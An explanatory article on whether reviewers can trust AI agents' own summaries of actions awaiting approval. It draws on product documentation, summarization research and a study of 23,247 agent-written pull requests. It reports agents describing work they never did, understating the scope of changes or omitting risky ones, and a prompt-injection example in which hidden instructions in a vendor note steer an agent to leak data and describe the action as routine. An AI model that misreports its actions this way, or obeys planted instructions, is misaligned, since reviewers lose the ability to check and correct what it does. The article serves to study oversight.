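# Model-written summaries of pending agent actions, and whether reviewers can rely on them

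## What does a reviewer see when an agent asks for approval?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending an email, editing a file, running a command or buying a train ticket. The model itself produces only text, and other software reads that text and carries out the actions it requests. Some of these actions cost money or are hard to undo, so many agent products require approval first. The agent fills in every detail of the action, and the software holds it until a person approves or rejects it. The waiting action is called a staged action, and the person who decides is the reviewer.

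The reviewer sees a screen that may show the exact email or command awaiting approval, a sentence or two in which the model describes it, or both. The description is quicker to read, and it is the only version many people could understand. But it is a separate piece of text, so it may not match the actual email or command.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send the Q3 summary to Dana. The agent stages an email to Dana that also copies a mailing list of 340 people and attaches the full workbook, including the salary sheet. On the approval screen, the model's description reads "Email Dana the Q3 summary." This accurately describes what the user wanted but omits the mailing list and the salary sheet, so a reviewer who relies on it will approve sending the salary sheet to 340 people.

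### From tool call to action

*Handle approvals and user input* describes the approval sequence. It is an undated guide from the AI company Anthropic for programmers who build agents on its Claude models. The sequence starts with a tool call, a structured message in which the model names a tool and fills in its fields. To edit a file, the model gives the file's path, the old text and the new text. To run a command in Bash, a common command-line program, it fills in `command`, `description` and, optionally, a time limit. The computer executes the text in `command`. The text in `description` is a phrase for people to read and has no effect on what runs.

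Before a tool call runs, the software checks it against a set of rules. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, looks first for a rule that forbids the call, then for one that requires asking the user, then for one that allows the call outright. Anthropic says the program, not the model, enforces these rules, so instructions to the model cannot loosen them. If the call needs approval, the software pauses the agent and passes the tool's name and fields to a function the application's developer wrote. The pause has no time limit, and the process can shut down and resume later from a saved session.

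The developer writes the function that builds the approval screen, and so decides what the reviewer sees. When an agent asks to run a command, Anthropic's sample code prints the command, followed by the model's description if it supplied one. For any other tool, the code prints all the fields. A developer could just as easily print only the description.

If the reviewer refuses, the model receives a message and may try another approach. An approval can include changes to the fields, which the application makes before the action runs. The model then receives the result without being told about the changes. The action uses the fields as they stand when it runs. In Dana's case, the mail server receives the recipients, the text and the attachment, but not the sentence that the reviewer read.

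Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows the same order but sends the details of an action and the approval request in separate messages. According to the spring 2026 version of OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, Codex first announces the pending item and then requests approval. For a file edit, the announcement contains the exact change as a diff, which shows line by line what the edit adds, removes or alters. The approval request contains little besides identifiers and an optional `reason`, so the application has to join the two messages by their shared identifier. If a developer displayed only the request, the reviewer would see none of the edit and possibly no reason either.

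### The artifact, a rendering and a summary

Three things can appear on an approval screen, and people often call all of them "the action". The artifact is the exact thing the agent will send, pay, run or merge, including all its fields and attachments. A rendering is a display of the artifact's fields generated by fixed code, with no model choosing the words. A summary is a model's natural-language account of the staged action.

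For Dana's email, the artifact includes every cell of the workbook. A rendering would probably show a "To" line, a "Cc" line, the body text and the name of the attached file. That is much better than the summary, because the reviewer can see that there is a mailing list and a workbook. But the "Cc" line may contain only a single address, such as a department's list, with no sign that it reaches 340 people, and the file name doesn't show that the workbook contains a salary sheet. To find the salary sheet, the reviewer has to open the file, or the developer has to write code that prints the names of the workbook's sheets and also counts the mailing list's members.

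A rendering can also leave things out, but its gaps are the same every time, and a developer can find them by reading the code. A model-written summary can have different gaps each time, depending on what the model writes.

The screen can show a short shell command in full, so what the reviewer sees is nearly the same as what the agent submitted. But the command may run code that isn't shown. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project's files define under that name.

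Showing the exact command does not help a reviewer who cannot understand it. In *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, complained of "opaque one-liners" and asked its makers for an "Explain" button. The user wanted it to show the expected outcome and common ways the command could go wrong, and to highlight risky patterns such as recursive deletion. The user could already ask the agent in chat, but the answer appeared away from the approval buttons and was easy to miss. *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals* (Holloran, 2026) gives developers the opposite advice under the heading "Show the arguments, not the model's story", where the arguments are the values in a tool call's fields. Both positions are reasonable, since the Cursor user cannot judge the exact text without help, but a reviewer who sees only the model's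 account cannot check whether it is accurate.

### Where the summary comes from

Summaries reach the screen by several routes, and the routes differ in what the model has in front of it when it writes.

| Where the text appears | When the model writes it | What the model writes it from |
|---|---|---|
| A description or justification field in the tool call | In the same output as the action | The conversation, the model's plan, and whatever part of the call it has already written |
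| A message in the chat | Usually before the tool call | The conversation and the plan; the artifact may not exist yet |
| A pull request description (the text attached to a proposed set of code changes) | After the edits | The agent's record of its own work, plus the diff if the agent reads it again |
| A separate model call | After the artifact is complete | Whatever the developer supplies: the artifact, the conversation or both |

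The first route uses the least compute because it needs no extra model call, but the order of the fields matters. A language model writes from left to right, so if it fills in the description first, it is describing a command it has not written yet. If the command comes first, as in Anthropic's list of the Bash fields, the model can at least draw on the finished command.

The description is still not an independent check, because the same model writes both the action and the description with the same understanding of the task. Suppose the agent mistook the workbook for the Q3 summary and attached it. It will then describe the attachment as the Q3 summary, even though it writes the description second, with the file name in view.

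The wording of an approval request depends on what the developer tells the model to write. OpenAI has shipped Codex with instructions to write a short question to the user in a field named `justification`, and they give the example "Do you want to download and install dependencies for this project?" A question like that states the purpose of the action but doesn't name any of the packages.

*An Action Is Not a Reason*, published in August 2026 by the makers of ConnectOnion, a toolkit for building agents, describes the same effect. The developers had asked an agent whether a machine was ready for release. The agent ran a command that reports the operating system's version, and the interface displayed a field called `reason` above the call. The model filled the field with self-justification, such as "I need to inspect the operating system because the user asked me". These sentences took up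 more room than the finding and restated the user's request. They also presented a motive the model had made up as something the developers had observed. The developers renamed the field `summary` and defined it as a short action phrase. When they replayed the check, the line read "Check the operating system", followed by the time taken, with the tool's name, arguments and raw result one click away. Where no summary exists, as in old recordings, the program now derives a fixed label from the tool's name.

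This is one team's experience with one replayed task, and the display was an activity log, not an approval screen. The difference matters for the second half of their design, because someone reading a log can open the raw arguments later if something looks odd, while a reviewer who approves an action without opening them has already let it run. The first half applies well enough to approval screens, because an agent filling in a field named `reason` is likely to argue for the action, and a reviewer needs a description of it.

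### What products display in late 2026

Claude Code shows the model's summary and the action itself on the same screen. Anthropic's current permissions documentation, which is undated but refers to version 2.1.290, shows a prompt titled "Bash command" with the model's description, "Run the test suite", above the exact command, `npm test`. The reviewer can approve once, approve and stop being asked about commands that begin the same way, approve and switch to a mode in which an automated classifier reviews actions, or refuse. The program offers to remember an approval only when the prompt can display everything that the remembered rule would allow. That is sensible, but no comparable constraint applies to the wording of the description, which is left to the model.

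Codex interrupts less often by default, because it edits files and runs commands inside the project folder without asking. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it asks before editing files elsewhere, running a command that needs the network, or making certain connected-app calls that have side effects. For a command, the application receives the command text, the folder and an optional reason. For a network request, OpenAI tells developers to display the destination host and protocol, and not to rely on the command as a meaningful preview. Codex also groups waiting requests to the same destination, so one approval can release several of them.

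The command-line version of GitHub Copilot runs read-only operations without asking, but asks before it edits files, opens web addresses or runs potentially destructive commands. The user can approve a tool once or for longer.

Designs differ more among agents that handle messages. Protocol's *Approvals & safety* shows a card for a message to a client, "Sarah K.", with the recipient's name and the full text above buttons to discard, edit or send. The message is short enough that the card shows practically everything that would be sent. According to Hanai, its assistant for running a business explains in chat what it wants to do and why, and the user replies yes or no in ordinary language, perhaps with a correction to the subject line. If Dana's email went through the Protocol design, with its recipients and attachment shown as plainly as the text, the mailing list would be on the screen,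 whereas in the Hanai design it would be there only if the bot mentioned it.

Agents from larger companies also stop for approval. Mistral AI's agent, Work, waits for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. The company's *Safety and approvals* gives email through Gmail or Outlook as an example. In ChatGPT, how often a person sees an approval screen depends partly on a setting. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists options to ask every time, to let the model read without asking, or to approve low-risk actions automatically.

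Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reported on November 13 that the wallet lets OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, buy things for a user, with a Face ID scan for each purchase. The scan is good evidence of who approved a payment, but not that the person had read the seller's name, the quantity or the delivery terms.

With OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a separate agent decides on requests that would otherwise wait for the user's approval. It bases its decisions on a compact transcript and the exact request.

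### How common each kind of screen is

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, May 2026) is the widest comparison of these designs. It examined 21 production agent systems as they stood in April, along with 59 academic papers and 26 security plug-ins. Fifteen of the 21 systems had runtime approval, meaning the agent pauses during its work for a person's decision. Only limits on what an agent can reach were more common, appearing in 16 systems.

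They also recorded what the prompts contain. Custom actions in ChatGPT and the default mode of Manus, a general-purpose agent, asked for permission with practically no context, which left users "essentially guessing". Claude Code and most of the plug-ins printed the raw command. Google's Gemini CLI and Microsoft's Agent Framework explained the risk in some of their prompts. For changes to files, Claude Code's edits and the pull requests of the coding agent Devin showed diffs. Cursor's administrator controls and GitHub Copilot's agent mode showed a summary that users could expand for details.

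Devin also asks for approval of a plan before it starts work. This is an extreme case of deciding from a summary, because the commands and edits do not exist yet. When Devin later opens a pull request, the reviewer can look at the diff and decide again.

Wang and colleagues point out that the most informative displays appear with the rarer kinds of approval. File edits come with diffs and plan-level checkpoints with plans, while the usual prompt shows a single command on one line. That pattern is probably right, but the survey is a limited guide to summaries. Its evidence on products comes from public documents, and after a shared trial on a fifth of the material, one researcher classified the rest while a second made spot checks. A more important limit is that the categories cover how much information is shown and what kind, but not who wrote it. The survey classes Claude Code as a raw-command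 system, though its current prompt shows a model-written description above the command. Either the prompt has changed since April or the classification left out the description. The survey therefore counts 15 systems that stop and ask for approval, but it is still unknown how many of them show the reviewer a model's own account of the action.

### How people use what agents display

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the detailed questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. These are self-reports from volunteers who may care about the subject more than most, so the survey probably overcounts careful readers. Salerno and colleagues also cite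 a figure of 93% for the share of Claude Code's permission prompts that users approve.

Many agents also display some of their reasoning as they work, explaining what they are doing and why. Reviewers can use this reasoning to work out what a request is for, much as they would use a summary of a single staged action. In the survey, 67.0% said they check reasoning traces, logs or the record of the agent's steps, compared with 73.9% who review the actual changes. Yet 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip the reasoning because of limited time, fatigue or the amount there is to read. One interviewee felt that following it closely turned a user of AI into a maintainer of AI. Another had seen the reasoning disappear from the screen once the final answer appeared.

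In the survey, 62.6% of respondents expressed doubt about whether agents do what they claim. One interviewee steps in whenever an agent reports a change without showing it. Another trusted the tool but said that this "doesn't mean it does what it claims to". A third had approved an action expecting one thing and watched the agent do another.

Such doubt is useful only if the reviewer has something to check the claim against, and people check different things. In the same survey, 31.8% said they look at the file a request names, and 25.2% said they concentrate on the command or title. A reviewer who looks at the file might question the workbook attached to Dana's email, provided the screen names it, but one who concentrates on the title would read "Email Dana the Q3 summary" and find nothing wrong.

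## What must a summary get right before someone can approve from it?

Someone who approves an action from its summary assumes that the summary is true and leaves out nothing important. Researchers who study automatic summarization treat false statements and omissions as separate problems, and in several audits omissions were more common.

### A true summary can still be unsafe

A summary is faithful if every statement in it is true of the artifact. "Email Dana the Q3 summary" is faithful because the email does go to Dana and the attached workbook does contain the Q3 summary. But a reviewer who relied on it would send the salary sheet to 340 people. Adding more true statements wouldn't necessarily help. "Email Dana the Q3 summary with a short cover note and the subject line 'Q3 figures'" is also accurate, but it still omits the salary sheet and the other recipients.

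One way to measure a summary's completeness is to break the source into separate claims and calculate the fraction that the summary supports, as *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) does for news articles. The score depends on which model lists the claims. In the paper's tests, one model extracted about 14 claims per article and another about 22. A shorter list of broader claims can give the same summary a higher score. Models also rated their own summaries higher than other models rated them.

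For approvals, a bigger problem is that every claim counts equally. Suppose a checker lists ten facts about Dana's email and the summary covers eight. The summary scores 80% whether the two missing facts are the subject line and the file size or the mailing list and the salary sheet. A consequential detail is a fact that would change the reviewer's decision. A summary of a staged action should therefore count as complete only if it includes every consequential detail, and each one it leaves out is an omission.

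Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, make a similar distinction for summaries of hospital records, between whether a sentence in the record is salient, meaning that it belongs in a summary, and whether the summary covers it. An omission is a salient sentence that the summary doesn't cover. They trained a model to identify salient sentences from 5,000 hospital admissions, using summaries that clinicians had written before language models were in wide use. For a new admission, the model ranks the sentences in the notes, and a language model checks whether the new summary covers the top 100. Two doctors reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each of 25 model-written summaries. On average, at least one doctor confirmed 5.6 of the ten as meaningful omissions.

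People have described code changes in writing for decades, so a similar archive may exist for software, but it is hard to think of one for outgoing emails or payments. For those, someone has to decide in advance which facts matter, such as a recipient outside the company or a bank account the payer has never used.

### Omissions are common and hard to notice

Medicine has some of the best evidence on omissions, because doctors can compare a summary with the patient's record. For *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI-written chart summaries. Most of the feedback was positive. Lin and colleagues counted 46 reports of omissions and only 5 of hallucinations (statements the record doesn't support). The physicians were busy and didn't check the summaries line by line, so both numbers are probably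 too low.

The gap between omissions and hallucinations is not always that wide. Lin and colleagues also cite an evaluation of emergency department summaries written by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in which 47% contained omissions and 42% hallucinations. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors found in those audits.

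A checker can look up a false statement in the source, but to notice an omitted fact it has to know what should have been there, because an omission "leaves no output span to verify" (*COVERAGE-TRACE*, 2026). Fox and colleagues tested how much this affects models that check other models' work. They built 500 pairs of clinical notes, in which one note was correct and the other contained a single error, and measured how often a model scored the flawed note lower. Guessing would give 50%. Across eight designs, the models scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered text, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Rewording the question or taking votes made little difference. Listing the facts from the consultation and checking each one against the note helped, but the better of two such methods still found only 37% of the notes with omissions.

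The pattern is similar in software. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. On code changes from GitHub, the best model scored 40 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed lines and wrong answers. When the researchers inserted lines instead, all three models they tried scored at least 86. Those models are well over a year old and current ones may do better on this exact task, but Fox and colleagues reported similar results in August 2026.

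People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing notes caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors. But this doesn't help much with approvals, because a reviewer who sees only the summary has nothing to compare it with.

### Would the reviewer decide the same way?

A summary can be faithful and still lead to the wrong approval, so reviewers need a stricter standard than faithfulness. A summary is good enough to decide from if the reviewer would make the same decision after reading the artifact it summarizes.

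Hsu and Tan (2021), in *Decision-Focused Summarization*, proposed a version of this standard, which they called decision faithfulness. They trained a model to predict a restaurant's later rating from its first ten online reviews, then selected a few sentences that led the model to nearly the same prediction as the full text. The model's squared error was 0.136 with the selected sentences and 0.135 with all ten reviews. Summaries from two general-purpose summarizers gave errors of 0.478 and 0.502, no better than the 0.475 from sentences chosen at random. Current models would presumably write better summaries than these older summarizers, but they would still need information about the decision the reader faces.

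In a more recent finance study, *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models condense companies' quarterly filings and earnings calls to about 4% of their length. Two other models then judged whether the company's prospects looked good, bad or neutral, once from the full text and once from the summary. With a standard prompt, the summary changed the judgment for 31.5% of filings and 24.9% of calls. Some of these changes were noise, since the same models' judgments also changed for 7.0% and 5.7% of documents when they reread the original. The rest came from summarizing, even though the summaries were fluent and factually plausible.

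Lee and colleagues found that the summaries tended to keep the headline results and drop the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret them. Such context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. Adding the missing context back restored the original judgment in 37% of the cases where it had changed, compared with 16% to 19% for adding the same number of other facts. Asking the summarizer to keep the qualifiers reduced the share of changed judgments on filings from 31.5% to 21.2%. Even when summaries had up to 40 bullet points, judgments still changed well above the rereading rate. The readers in this study were models, and people may react differently to a missing caveat.

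Models also drop qualifiers when they summarize scientific research. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the original texts. Three of the ten models tested stated broader conclusions than the original in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in model-written summaries as in summaries written by people.

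Whether a summary is enough also depends on who reads it and why. *Automatic summarising*, an early paper on the subject, lists the situation, the audience and the use as the most important influences on a good summary. If the head of payroll reviews Dana's email, "attaches the Q3 workbook" may be enough, because they know what is in the workbook. Most other people would need to see the words "salary sheet".

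The definition needs two refinements before anyone can use it as a test. It has to assume someone who reads and understands the whole artifact. Otherwise, a summary that omits the salary sheet would pass whenever the reviewer would probably have missed that sheet in the workbook too.

The test also has to concentrate on bad actions. If an agent is about to send the right file to the right person, almost any summary, even an empty one, leads to the right decision because the reviewer would approve anyway. When 98% of staged actions are fine, a screen that always displayed "Looks good" would lead to the same decision as reading the artifact 98% of the time. The important measure is the mention rate, which is how often the summary of a bad action states the reason to reject it.

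### Why not always show the artifact?

If a summary can only lose information, showing the artifact is always the better choice for a reader with unlimited time and attention. Blackwell (1951) proved this in a general form in *Comparison of Experiments*.

The statistician Blackwell defined one source of information as more informative than another if people using it can do at least as well on every possible decision. He showed that this holds whenever someone can produce the second source from the first, perhaps with some random variation. A summary written only from the artifact is produced this way. Someone with the artifact could write the same summary and decide from it alone, doing exactly as well as someone who had only the summary. They could do better by also using the rest of the artifact.

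The result depends on the summary being written from the artifact alone. Many summaries also draw on the conversation or the agent's earlier work, so they can contain information that the artifact lacks. Blackwell proved a converse for cases with two possible states, such as an action being either bad or fine. If one source is at least as good as another for every decision, the second can be produced from the first. So a summary that contains relevant information from outside the artifact, such as the user's request that the agent not share salaries, will be better than the artifact for at least some decisions.

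The other assumption is that reading takes no effort. Dana's workbook might have a dozen sheets, and a reviewer with thirty other requests waiting may read only the first. Under those conditions, more information can lead to worse decisions. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) studies a sender who cares only about how good the reader's decision is, and a reader who also has to bear the effort of processing the information. It shows that full information is always best only when there is a single issue to learn about. When there are several, the sender can sometimes improve the decision by withholding some information so that the reader pays attention to what matters more.

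*Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) includes an example in which a teacher prepares a student for an exam where each answer is true, false or uncertain. The teacher wants the student to get the best possible score, but studying takes effort. When it takes quite a lot of effort, the teacher does best by presenting only one side of some of the uncertain questions. The student gets a distorted picture of those questions but is more attentive overall, and scores better than with the full material.

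On this view, hiding details about a payment cannot help if the only open question is the amount. An email raises several questions, such as who will receive it, what is attached and whether the wording is right, so a summary could help by leaving out what doesn't matter. But the teacher in the example knows which parts of the material are important. An agent that has attached the wrong file by mistake has not detected the error, so its summary may leave out the one fact the reviewer needs. The theory supports filtering by someone who knows what to keep, such as a developer who writes fixed code to put the recipients and attachments at the top of the screen.

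A little evidence comes from studying people. Hsu and Tan showed paid online workers short extracts from the reviews of two restaurants and asked which restaurant would have the higher rating later. The workers did better than chance only when the sentences had been selected for that decision, not with the three other kinds of extract. The researchers considered comparing these extracts with all ten reviews, but dropped the idea because people in a pilot found the full text overwhelming. The study therefore shows that the choice of sentences matters, but not whether a good summary is better than the original.

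### How summaries mislead

A false statement is the simplest failure. For example, the summary reads "Refund €40", but the amount field contains 400. This can happen when a model writes from its plan or its memory of the conversation without checking the finished artifact. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, sorted mismatches between agents' descriptions and their code into eight types. The most common was the phantom change, where the description includes work that isn't in the code, such as new tests when the agent added none. Even one wrong word can make a summary false. In the study of AI-written chart summaries, one summary described a patient's heart valve disease as "severe" when the record had "moderate".

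Omissions, by contrast, occur because a model chooses what to mention based on its interpretation of the task. In Dana's case, the task was to send Dana the Q3 summary, and the mailing list wasn't part of it. A tight length limit makes omissions more likely because the model first cuts details that seem incidental.

Understated scope is a kind of omission in which the summary names the right action but makes it sound smaller than it is. "Remove outdated customer records" could mean deleting 12 records or 12,000. Sometimes the agent describes the change it was asked to make and leaves out others it made along the way. In other cases the model never saw the number, as with Dana's mailing list, which appeared as a single address. A database command may also give only a rule for choosing records, not the number that match.

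Vague wording is a problem because it can be true of very different actions. "Update the supplier's details" is accurate whether the agent corrects a phone number or replaces the bank account that receives payments. Models write this way when they describe work before the details are settled, or when they fill in a template. Gong and colleagues found pull requests with generic or boilerplate text, and advise reviewers to look out for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which the agent presumably wrote at the start and never replaced.

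A summary can be specific and still describe the purpose of an action instead of what the action does. "Free up 40 GB so the build can finish" gives an exact figure and a reason but omits that the command will delete last month's backups. This usually happens because the developer has instructed the model to give a reason, as with the `justification` field in Codex, or because the model is paraphrasing the user's request. Such summaries are persuasive because the reviewer usually agrees with the purpose, and often is the person who asked for it.

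An accurate summary can become outdated if the agent changes the action after the model writes it. Suppose an agent prepares a payment of €1,200 and describes it correctly, then finds a corrected invoice and changes the amount to €12,000. If the software stores the summary separately and nothing triggers a new one, the reviewer sees the old amount. The summary can also become outdated after approval, if the agent changes the fields before the action runs. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recommend showing the exact action as a separate program recorded it, and checking again if the fields change after review.

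Finally, the reason to reject an action may lie outside the action itself. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". A vendor's note contains hidden instructions, which the agent follows, copying the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable. To see the problem, a reviewer has to know that the file contains raw rows and remember the user's original restriction. A model that receives only the pending action cannot mention that restriction in its summary. Here, a summary written from the whole history could be more useful than a perfect display of the artifact.

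These failures overlap. The five-word summary of Dana's email describes the intent, understates the scope and omits the salary sheet. A check for faithfulness would catch false statements and most stale summaries, because stale summaries usually contain something that is no longer true. It would miss the other failures, which can all occur in a summary with no false statements.

### When does a summary catch more than direct reading?

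The figures in this example are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic. An agent stages 1,000 actions, of which 20 are bad. The mention rate is 80%, so the summaries of 16 bad actions state the reason to reject them. The response rate is 90%, meaning the reviewer acts on 90% of the problems that summaries state, and so rejects 14.4 bad actions on average. The reviewer approves the other 5.6, of which 4 had summaries that left out the problem and 1.6 had summaries that stated it but the reviewer did not act on it.

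Another reviewer ignores the summaries and reads the artifacts. Artifacts can be long and technical, and people get tired, so this reviewer catches only 6 of the 20, or 30%. The summaries are clearly better.

If the bad actions come from the agent misunderstanding its task, the same misunderstanding shapes the summary. For example, an agent might attach the wrong file and describe it as the right one. If the mention rate falls to 20%, the summaries include only 4 of the 20 problems, and the reviewer catches 3.6. A reviewer who reads the artifacts still catches 6, because that doesn't depend on what the agent understood.

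| What the reviewer reads | Mention rate | Bad actions caught | Bad actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 80% | 14.4 | 5.6 |
| Artifacts | Not applicable | 6 | 14 |
| Summaries, when the agent has misunderstood | 20% | 3.6 | 16.4 |

The general rule follows directly. With B bad actions, a mention rate m and a response rate r, a reviewer who relies on summaries catches B × m × r. A reviewer who reads the artifacts with a catch rate c catches B × c. B appears on both sides and cancels out, so summaries catch more only when

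m × r > c.

If the response rate is 90% and reviewers reading the artifact directly catch 30% of problems, a summary has to mention more than one third of problems to do better than direct reading. If a better display raised the catch rate from direct reading to 60%, the summary would have to mention more than two thirds. The case for summaries is therefore strongest when artifacts are hardest to read, and it weakens as their display improves.

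A single mention rate can hide large differences between kinds of problems. Suppose that 10 of 20 bad actions involve risks the agent noticed, and the summaries mention 80% of them. The other 10 come from misunderstandings, and the summaries mention 20% of those. The average mention rate is 50%, and the reviewer catches 9 of the 20 bad actions, more than direct reading would. But 7.2 of those 9 involve risks the agent had noticed. Among the 10 misunderstandings, the reviewer catches only 1.8, while direct reading would catch 3.

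False alarms can also lower the response rate. Suppose the summaries wrongly flag 10% of the 980 good actions. The reviewer then sees 98 false warnings along with the 16 real ones, so about one warning in seven is justified, and the reviewer may start to ignore them. If the response rate fell from 90% to 50%, the reviewer would catch 8 bad actions instead of 14.4.

The rule compares reviewers who use only one source, but someone who reads both could do better than either. If the two ways of catching a problem were independent, a reviewer with the 80% mention rate would catch about 16 of the 20. They probably aren't fully independent, because a problem that is hard to see in the artifact may also be hard for the model to notice, and a reassuring summary may lead people to read the artifact less carefully.

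Many reviewers will also want to know how likely an action is to be bad when its summary mentions no problem. In the first case, assuming no false alarms, 984 actions have clean summaries, made up of the 980 good actions and the 4 bad ones whose summaries left out the problem. The chance that an action with a clean summary is bad is therefore 4 in 984, or about 0.4%, compared with 2% before reading the summary. With a mention rate of 20%, 16 of the 996 actions with clean summaries are bad, or 1.6%, so the reviewer learns very little from a clean summary.

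A 0.4% chance of losing the full amount is probably safe for a €50 order, because the expected loss is about 20 cents, less than the cost of a minute spent checking. For an unrecoverable payment of €500,000, the same chance means an expected loss of about €2,000. Even if a reviewer who opens the artifact catches only 30% of errors, opening it would save around €600 on average, which is well worth a few minutes.

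The 0.4% is also an average over all kinds of actions, and the rate may be different for high-stakes ones. Suppose 900 of the 984 are routine and all 4 bad ones are among the other 84. Each of those 84 then has a nearly 5% chance of being bad, although its summary looks just as clean as the others. An attacker can make this worse by using hidden instructions both to steer an agent towards a harmful payment and to have it describe the payment as routine.

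## How often do descriptions of pending changes misstate them?

The best evidence comes from pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers merge or reject. For open-source projects on GitHub, both the description and the diff are public, so researchers can compare thousands of descriptions with the actual changes. That is much harder with emails and payments, which are mostly private.

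In one large study, an automatic score flagged 1.7% of agent-written descriptions as poor matches for the code. The share of clearly wrong descriptions was probably higher, perhaps 2% to 5%. The study didn't measure how often descriptions leave out the reason to reject a change.

### Scoring 23,247 pull requests

Gong and colleagues studied 23,247 closed pull requests that five coding agents had submitted to fairly popular open-source projects. They gave each description a score from 0 to 1 for how well it matched the change:

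score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

The scope part compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed. The file-type part checks whether the agent changed the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation. The task-type part checks whether the wording fits the request's label, such as "bug fix". File type has the largest weight because it gives the most concrete evidence. For example, a description that claims new tests is wrong if no test file changed.

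To choose a cutoff, two of the researchers read 600 of the requests and labeled each description aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. They counted partially aligned descriptions as aligned and found that a cutoff of 0.61 best reproduced their labels. Of all the requests, 406 (1.7%) scored below 0.61.

| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Merged if flagged | Merged if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
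| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |

The rate for Copilot was about 20 times the rate for Devin. Some of the other figures are based on very few cases. Claude Code's 0.9%, for example, represents two requests. The rate also varied by type of work. The score flagged 4.0% of routine maintenance requests and 3.5% of those that reorganized existing code, but only 1.0% of those that added tests or documentation.

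Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 partially aligned or misaligned descriptions by type. Of these, 45.4% described changes the agent hadn't made, 22.0% understated the scope of the change, and 18.8% contained placeholder or boilerplate text. The mix varied by agent. Descriptions of changes the agent hadn't made accounted for 74.0% of Copilot's cases, while understated scope accounted for 52.8% of Cursor's.

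For a reviewer, a description that understates the scope of a change is usually more dangerous than one that claims work the agent didn't do. If an agent says it added a test but didn't, merging the request leaves the project without that test, as it was before. But merging a request with an unmentioned change puts that change into the project. There are exceptions, such as a claimed security fix that doesn't exist.

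### What the 1.7% leaves out

Of the 600 hand-labeled requests, 42 had misaligned descriptions. The score flagged 23 of these and missed 19, a recall of 0.548. It also raised 8 false alarms, so about three quarters of its flags were correct (a precision of 0.742).

If the same rates applied to the whole collection, about 300 of the 406 flagged descriptions and about 250 unflagged ones would be misaligned, for an overall rate of 2.4%. That rate is probably too low, because the 600 requests weren't a simple random sample. The researchers selected them by agent, task type and score range, and low scores were about three times as common in the sample as in the full collection. The sample therefore makes the score look better at finding misaligned descriptions than it is.

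Another estimate uses the 569 descriptions in the sample that the score didn't flag, of which 19 (3.3%) were misaligned. If that rate held for all 22,841 unflagged requests, there would be about 760 missed cases, and the total misaligned share would rise to 4.6%. This could be too high, since the sample may also have had too many requests just above the cutoff. The 2% to 5% range comes from these two calculations and covers only clear mismatches.

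The formula also flags some errors much more readily than others. If each part runs from 0 to 1, as the total does, a description that fails completely on file types can score at most 0.6 and is always flagged, while one that fails completely on scope can still score 0.7 and pass. A one-sentence description of an enormous change would therefore pass if its file types and wording fit the change.

The sampling also affects the breakdown by type. The 432 descriptions came from a pool of 974 requests, 374 of which the researchers had added because the score flagged them. The score is best at detecting claims of missing changes, so their 45.4% share is probably inflated, and understated scope probably accounts for more than 22.0%.

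A description that omits a change can still score well. Suppose an agent makes a program retry failed calls to a payment service, adds tests, and turns off a security check, all in the same pull request. Its description covers the first two changes accurately and at a sensible length but leaves out the third. The description scores well because the length, file types and wording all fit. This is the same kind of omission as the salary sheet in Dana's email.

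Even a perfect count of defective descriptions wouldn't give the mention rate. If 20 of 1,000 staged actions are bad, and the summaries of all 20 leave out the problem while the other 980 summaries are complete, only 2% of the summaries are defective, but the mention rate is zero. To measure the mention rate, researchers would have to start with changes that reviewers should reject and then read their descriptions. Gong and colleagues started with all closed requests, good and bad.

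### Did maintainers notice?

Maintainers merged 28.3% of the flagged requests and 80.0% of the others. A large part of this gap comes from one agent, so it may not mean that maintainers spot bad descriptions and reject the changes. Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 flagged requests, and maintainers merged only 8 of those. Without Copilot, they merged 62% of flagged requests and about 82% of the rest, so the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to 20.

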